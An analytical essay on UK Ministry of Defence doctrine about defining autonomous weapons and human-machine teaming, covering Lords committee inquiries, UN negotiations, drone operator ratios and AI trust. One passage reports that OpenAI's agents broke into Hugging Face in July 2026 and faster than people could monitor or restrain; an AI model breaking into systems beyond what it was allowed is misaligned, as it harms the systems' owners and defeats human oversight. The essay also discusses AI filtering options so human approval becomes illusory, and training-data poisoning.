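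The ministry did not amend its doctrine. The web page for the UK Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (JDP 0-30.2)* (2017) lists its last update as January 2018, three months before the committee reported. The campaign group Article 36, in *Shifting definitions* (2018), nonetheless saw "welcome flexibility" in the human-machine teaming note, and thought that pressure from the committee and others had probably produced it. The note is dated the month after the committee's report, so it is doubtful that the report itself contributed.

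A second committee, on AI in weapon systems, began work in January 2023. It heard 35 witnesses and received nearly 70 written submissions, according to Drone Wars UK's *Proceed with caution* (2023). One submission, Watts's *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, summarised the case against the old definition: it set a technical standard that machines might never meet, and it differed from the definitions others used.

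The committee agreed that Britain needed a workable definition. It proposed calling a weapon fully autonomous if, once switched on, it can find, choose and attack targets with lethal force "without further intervention by an operator". A partially autonomous weapon could make some decisions about functions such as identifying or engaging a target. Drone Wars UK complained that the committee's members all came from the core of the political and military establishment. If so, their proposal is harder to dismiss as the work of people who wanted to disarm Britain.

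In its February 2024 reply to the committee, the UK Ministry of Defence said it did not intend to adopt any official definition "at this time". It feared that campaigners would use one as the starting point for a treaty banning certain weapons, while Russia was at war in Ukraine and other potential adversaries were unlikely to show restraint. It also objected that the committee's wording described what a weapon could do rather than what its users would let it do, so a ban based on that wording might cover a system whose autonomous functions were permanently switched off.

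The second objection is fair, but better drafting could meet it. The first has nothing to do with whether the definition is accurate. Nobody can check whether Britain is keeping its promise not to build autonomous weapons if the government will not say what they are. In the same reply, the ministry agreed that training is essential "before personnel operate or are given operational command of AWS" (autonomous weapon systems), although in 2017 Britain had no such weapons and no intention of developing any. The ministry may have been borrowing the committee's vocabulary.

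### What replaced the definition

The ministry has withdrawn JDP 0-30.2 in favour of *UK Air Power* (JDP 0-30), and Watts described it as withdrawn in his evidence to the 2023 inquiry. In 2018, DCDC cited the official glossary for its definitions of "automated system" and "autonomous system", but the 2023 edition, the UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Terminology Supplement to NATOTerm*, has no entry for either term. Under the supplement, staff should use the *Concise Oxford English Dictionary* first, then NATO's terminology, and a British definition only if neither will do.

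Other definitions were used instead. POST's *Automation in Military Operations* (2022), a briefing for Parliament, gives a definition from the ministry's science laboratory, which describes autonomy as using AI to decide on a course of action. It does not mention understanding a commander's intent. In the Lords debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate* (2024), Lord Browne, a former Defence Secretary, said he understood the government to be using NATO's definition of "autonomy". He called this a small step forward, but complained that the definition did not explain terms such as "desired", "goals" and "unpredictable".

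More importantly, the ministry moved from defining a type of weapon to requiring human control over it. Its policy "Ambitious, safe, responsible", published in June 2022 alongside the Defence AI Strategy, sets out five ethical principles: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, reducing bias and harm, and reliability. It also requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Such weapons are autonomous under most other definitions, so the policy allows for the possibility that Britain will have them and addresses how people will control them.

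The appropriate form of human involvement depends on the circumstances. In its 2024 reply, the ministry suggested that a battle at sea or a fast air defence system might justify more autonomy than a crowded city. People can be involved at any point in a weapon's life, from design and testing to when an operator sets limits before launch, and some may work outside the ministry.

Context-appropriate control is a better standard than the old definition because it at least applies to the loitering munition. It depends on whether the search area was small enough, whether civilians were likely to be there and whether the operator knew the weapon's limits. But the 2023 committee found the term difficult to define, and a government could claim that almost any weapon had suitable human involvement at some stage.

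A later UK Ministry of Defence directive, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936), requires confidence in an AI system to match the reliance placed on it. The people who own the risk must judge whether the evidence is good enough, and must keep doing so throughout the system's life. The directive has no scale for measuring dependability.

### Britain at the UN

States discuss these weapons in a group of government experts under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Britain has held that existing humanitarian law is enough to regulate them and that the expert group is the right place to negotiate. The 2023 committee wanted Britain to go further and take a lead in swiftly reaching an international agreement that would prohibit any system unable to comply with the law.

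According to the ministry's 2024 reply, in March 2023 Britain co-sponsored draft articles on autonomous weapon systems, including measures to prevent those that by their nature could never be used lawfully. Two months later, it joined 51 other states in a statement on human responsibility and control. Such rules mostly restate the law that already binds Britain, which is presumably why it could support them. Britain was proposing international rules for autonomous weapon systems less than a year before it told the Lords that it would not officially define them.

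In late 2023, Britain joined a consensus instructing the group to draw up "a set of elements of an instrument" by 2025, ahead of a review of the whole convention in 2026. The mandate left the nature of the instrument open, so Britain could take part in the final rounds without committing to a treaty. Before those rounds, it had already put on record its objection to an official definition and its view that the law already prohibits the conduct that worried the Lords.

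## What is human-machine teaming, and did defence policy take it up?

Human-machine teaming means dividing military tasks between people and machines so that the combination outperforms an opponent. DCDC made the case for it in a 2018 note, which the ministry's later work on command and control drew on. The link to wider defence policy is much weaker, because the ministry could have got the similar language there from elsewhere, most obviously from the Americans.

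DCDC's advice about how people and machines fail together remains sound, but its evidence that a human-machine team outperforms a machine alone was weak from the start.

### Which jobs go to the machine

In its 2018 note, the UK Ministry of Defence says that whether a machine can take over a task depends on how readily someone can codify it, by giving it clear rules, a measure of success and features a machine can recognise. The note calls it a poor assumption that machines will take over the easiest mental work first and the hardest last. On this test, machines can do accounting and review legal documents, but they can't wait on tables or care for the elderly, although these jobs usually pay much less.

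The military counterpart of the waiter is the infantry soldier clearing a building. Soldiers open doors, shift rubble and climb ladders almost without thinking, but these tasks are very difficult for robots. A soldier must also decide whether the person ahead is an enemy or a child who has picked up a gun. DCDC expected machines to take over such jobs last. Until then, machines would search, count and classify, while people judged the context and took responsibility for the risk.

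DCDC thought that automating everything possible and leaving people whatever remained would produce cheap systems that cope badly with surprises. It also noted that a machine does not always serve the same political purpose as the person it replaces. The Chinese navy once took an American underwater drone from the sea and returned it five days later. DCDC thought China would probably have treated a crewed warship differently, and that allies and enemies would not count robots as "boots on the ground".

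The codifying test works better for conventional software than for machine learning, which is mostly what the note is about. Neural networks learned to recognise faces from examples, without anyone writing down the rules. The division of work between people and machines was already shifting when DCDC wrote the note, and DCDC half acknowledged this. It listed images among the data that algorithms handle badly, but added a few lines later that machines increasingly outperform people at recognising them.

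### Battleships and aircraft

DCDC expected robots and AI to arrive in three overlapping phases. In the first, "augment", they help existing forces with jobs such as surveillance and data processing, mostly under remote control. In the second, "parallel", they work alongside older equipment as its equal. In the third, "supersede", they make some of that equipment obsolete, sometimes indirectly. For example, swarms of cheap munitions could leave heavy tanks with little use by destroying the tankers that carry their fuel.

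The argument for this sequence comes from the years between the world wars, when navies spent most of their money on battleships. Battleships almost tripled in displacement, doubled the range of their main guns and became 50% faster, but these changes only made them better at what they already did. Aircraft began as scouts that helped the guns find their targets, but by 1941 aircraft carriers dominated war at sea. DCDC concluded that money spent on a mature technology buys small improvements, while modest spending on a young one can transform it.

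That is a fair lesson about investment, but one historical analogy whose outcome we already know can't show that robots will follow the same path. A planner in 1925 needed to know which new technology to back, and many of those technologies failed. The aircraft also needed carriers, which were large, expensive and few. Cheap drones may likewise depend on expensive ships, satellites and data networks that an enemy can attack instead.

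DCDC had better evidence on cost, a problem that armies can see without a theory of technological succession. In 2017 an American general revealed that an ally had fired a $3 million Patriot missile at a quadcopter that sold for $200.

### How many drones can one person control?

Cheap machines add mass only if they don't each need their own operator. The 2018 note reports 2016 trials by the ministry's science laboratory and the company QinetiQ, in which operators could handle up to four or five systems at once, provided none needed concentrated attention. An operator could watch video from four circling drones, but flying one through difficult terrain while avoiding threats took all of the operator's attention and left the other drones unwatched.

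At four or five drones per operator, a force with 40 drones would need eight to ten operators. If the 40 behave as a single swarm, directed as one unit, it would need only one. DCDC reported that operators in trials had effectively controlled swarms of 80 or more.

It takes that figure from a study it dates to 2004. *Scaling-up Human Control for Large UAV Teams*, a 2006 chapter by Lewis, Polvichai and colleagues with the same title and lead author as that study, is about "wide area search munitions", a cross between a drone and a munition. The chapter's abstract describes what these weapons might do, but doesn't include the number 80 or any trial results. The figure is therefore a doubtful basis for deciding how many operators a force needs.

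Later work shows how much depends on the swarm acting as one. Lee, Chien and colleagues (2009), in *Human Teams for Large Scale Multirobot Control*, reported that people guiding robots from point to point in a search-and-rescue task were at or over their limits with 12 robots. The researchers then gave two operators 24 robots, either 12 each or all 24 to share, as staff in a call centre share calls. Operators with their own robots searched slightly more ground but found no more victims. DCDC wanted drones to form a flexible pool that many operators could draw on. The experiment gives little support to sharing as a way to get more from each operator, but DCDC's main reason for it was that the person best placed to use a drone may not be the one who launched it.

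The single-operator figure is also the one most likely to fail in battle. If jamming breaks up the swarm and all 40 drones need individual attention, the force immediately needs eight to ten operators, or 40 if every drone needs flying by hand, and it has one. A commander who plans for a single operator saves a lot on salaries but loses the drones when this happens.

DCDC proposed letting commanders vary the level of automation with the risk. An operator could leave drones on automatic for simple, low-risk tasks and take closer control of one approaching a village. Permissions would limit what each person could do. For example, a watchkeeper in an operations room might briefly aim an aircraft's camera but could not fly the aircraft. Mission command gives subordinates freedom to act within the commander's intent, and DCDC saw its approach as applying the same principle to machines.

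The system must still warn people early enough for them to understand the problem. DCDC pointed out that people struggle to stay attentive while monitoring and that unused skills fade, and cited the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. It also quoted an American general who described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Varying the level of automation doesn't solve this, because the more often operators leave a drone to run on its own, the less practised they will be when they have to take over.

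### Trust, and decisions that only look human

In the 2018 note, the UK Ministry of Defence names four things that affect how far people trust a machine:

- **Mechanical understanding:** they know how it works.
- **Predictability:** they can anticipate what it will do.
- **Familiarity:** they have often seen it work.
- **Context:** they adjust to conditions, as drivers do on ice.

Modern AI does badly on the first two, since often nobody can explain its decisions and a tiny change in the input can produce a very different output. DCDC gives the example of software that correctly identified a panda in a photograph with 57.7% confidence. After someone altered the pixels in ways no human eye could detect, the software identified the animal as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence, so an operator who relied on the confidence score would have trusted the wrong answer more.

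The remaining reason people trust a machine is familiarity, which doesn't show that their trust is justified. A system that has worked 500 times in exercises will feel reliable to its crew, even though no enemy was trying to fool it.

DCDC's most useful warning is that AI can filter information so that only one choice looks rational. The operator then approves that choice, and everyone can truthfully report that a human decided. DCDC called this "the illusion of a human made decision". For example, a commander might be free to choose among three plans, but if two are plainly terrible, the software's selection has already determined the outcome. A rule that a person must approve every strike would not catch this, because the commander did approve the plan.

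By 2024 the difficulties of teaming were clearer, but enthusiasm for it had not faded. Jane Walker and Lucy Smeddle called its growing use in decisions "inevitable, necessary, and desirable" in *How do human machine teamed decision makers make decisions* (2024), a UK government information note that DCDC released unedited. They placed decisions on a scale from human-only to fully autonomous, with each decision's position depending on factors such as time, data, law, risk and trust.

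Much of the rest of Walker and Smeddle's note gives reasons for caution. They held that machines would learn without understanding until AGI arrived, and that it was unclear who is accountable for an AI model's errors. In April 2024, the best public language model they could find still made things up 2.5% of the time, which would mean about 25 faulty answers a day for a headquarters that asked 1,000 questions. If an enemy had poisoned a model's training data, developers could try to make the model forget the data, but Walker and Smeddle thought the available methods too uncertain where the results might be lethal. The note makes a decent case that teaming is necessary, because people cannot read all the data themselves, but a weaker case that it is desirable.

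### Does a team beat a machine working alone?

The 2018 note's main example of a successful team comes from chess. Two American amateurs with three computers won a 2005 tournament that let people and computers enter in any combination, beating grandmasters who had computers of their own. Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, concluded that a weak player with a machine and a better process was superior to a strong computer alone, and to a strong player with a machine and a worse process.

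This is only one tournament, and chess is an odd game to choose because it has fixed rules, complete information and an unambiguous result. By DCDC's own test of what can be codified, machines should eventually take over the whole task. A footnote three pages later describes how DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned to play at the very highest level in four hours by playing only against itself, without human coaching.

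DCDC could reply that war is unlike chess because enemies lie and nobody agrees on the rules. That is a good reason to keep people involved, but it also means the chess result is not evidence about war.

Recent evidence does not settle the question either. The Swedish breast-screening trial supports teaming much more strongly than a chess tournament does, but it compared radiologists with and without AI and had no group whose scans were read by AI alone. Epoch AI's tests of recent models suggest that people can still contribute to open-ended work, but do not show whether adding them to the AI would help. Neither study included an adversary.

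Tying the note's expiry to AGI is also a problem, because AlphaZero is narrow AI and needed no human partner. People can become a hindrance at one task before machines match them at every task. The case for teaming can therefore lapse one task at a time, long before AGI, and DCDC set no test for recognising when this has happened.

### Cyber attack "by 2020 or soon thereafter"

DCDC expected AI to change cyber operations before anything else, because software already works in code and has few limits on power or bandwidth. The hardest attackers to stop wait for a defender to make a mistake, which in 2018 took skilled people a lot of time. The UK Ministry of Defence expected AI to automate the search for weaknesses and outpace human-controlled defences. Someone who knew little about internet security could then buy or steal an AI system and attack with it. The ministry thought this would probably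 be "a live issue by 2020 or soon thereafter".

DCDC's wording makes it almost impossible for the date to be wrong, but the issue was certainly current by July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. DCDC was right that AI could do the skilled work of an attack. It was less accurate about who would be behind it, since nobody had stolen these agents or bought them for the purpose. The break-in better fits another of the note's warnings, that automated systems act faster than people can monitor and restrain them, and that unexpected interactions between online agents can get out of control. DCDC's example was the "flash crash" of May 2010, when trading programs briefly wiped trillions of dollars off American shares.

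### From headquarters staff to software agents

The UK Ministry of Defence first applied teaming to headquarters in *Future of Command and Control* (JCN 2/17, 2017), eight months before the 2018 note. It describes a five-level scale of headquarters. DCDC described the fourth level, where people and software agents work in parallel to support the commander, as "currently achievable". The fifth level is an aspiration, where agents that learn from experience do most of the staff work under human supervision.

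DCDC was more cautious about what this would save. It disputed some people's assumption that a commander could command more units if they were automated. It argued that automated systems tend to fail catastrophically, or to hand the problem to an unprepared person at the moment of greatest stress, and that planners should lower their expectations. It used much of the same wording in 2018.

JCN 2/17 also asked the ministry to treat command and control as a capability, like a fleet of aircraft, with a senior champion responsible for it. Seven years later, Peter Houghton of the ministry's science laboratory wrote in a UK government information note that the idea had won some acceptance but that "tangible changes are rare". He was referring to this idea, not to human-machine teaming, and DCDC released his note unedited, so this is one insider's judgement rather than an official finding.

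His explanation is still relevant to human-machine teaming. The ministry was used to buying equipment, and its programmes for command systems concentrated on computers and communications. Responsibility for people, training and organisation lay elsewhere, and only someone at a very senior level could bring these together with the equipment. A human-machine team needs all of them, so a ministry organised this way may buy the machine without getting a working team.

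The ministry has withdrawn JCN 2/17. In its September 2025 replacement, JCCN 1/25, the UK Ministry of Defence calls the earlier ideas valid "but insufficient" and proposes three uses of AI in a headquarters:

- Agents that predict how the people and groups involved in a crisis will respond.
- Agents that suggest the conditions a campaign must achieve to succeed.
- "Argumentation" software that records the reasoning behind decisions, looks for inconsistencies and interrupts the discussion when it finds one.

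The third could help expose the illusion of a human decision, since it might point out an option that nobody had considered. It could also deepen that illusion, because if similar models supply the forecast, the plan and the criticism, their outputs may all agree while sharing the same mistake. The ministry requires a person to keep overall control and accountability, and counts deception and technical failure among AI's limitations, but it does not repeat the 2018 warning about filtered choices.

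These proposals also show how slowly practice has moved. The ministry called its three examples plausible to create eight years after DCDC had said a headquarters of people and agents was already achievable. In 2017 DCDC complained that headquarters had become too large, and in 2018 it expected automation to shrink them. In 2025 the ministry still wrote that the trend towards larger headquarters "must be reversed".

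### Citation or resemblance?

The best evidence that the UK Ministry of Defence's *Human-Machine Teaming (JCN 1/18)* (2018) had influence is its place on the list of documents underpinning JCCN 1/25. Walker and Smeddle's information note is also on the list. The list doesn't show which ideas the ministry took from each document, but the ministry credits its three uses of AI to a project by its science laboratory on "machine speed" command and control. The page for JCN 1/18 carried no withdrawal notice in May 2026.

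In 2017 DCDC wrote that commanders must study the critical new tools of their trade, such as sensors, AI and automation. A 2025 note repeats the sentence with small changes, but its only example of a tool is relationships with partners in government, NATO and elsewhere. The shared wording shows that the new note drew on the old one, although it uses the sentence to make a different point.

Outside the command and control papers, the evidence that defence policy took up human-machine teaming is mostly resemblance. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Introducing the Integrated Operating Concept*, from 2020, lists what the force will need after 2030, including a mix of crewed, uncrewed and autonomous platforms joined by a "combat cloud" of shared data. DCDC had proposed both the mix and the cloud in its 2018 note, but the list mentions neither the note nor human-machine teaming. DCDC had taken the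 term "combat cloud" from a 2016 paper by a retired American general, David Deptula, and the ministry could have taken it from there too.

Teaming was not a British invention either. DCDC said in a footnote to the 2018 note that the US Defense Department's "third offset" strategy already referred extensively to "man-machine teaming", and that British military audiences knew the strategy well. By January 2024 the term was familiar enough that the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, published Kaushal, Lynch and colleagues' *Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming*. The term's appearance in a British document is therefore weak evidence that the author had read DCDC.

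The policy that accompanied the Defence AI Strategy in 2022 called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons, which resembles DCDC's argument that context should decide how much to automate. But military lawyers had been judging weapons by the circumstances of their use long before DCDC's 2018 note, so the phrase could have arisen without it.

With the Strategic Defence Review of 2025, the documented influence runs the other way, from government policy to concept. The UK Ministry of Defence's JCCN 1/25, published after the review, cites it for a dispersed force of crewed, uncrewed and autonomous systems, and for the common digital foundation that would connect them.
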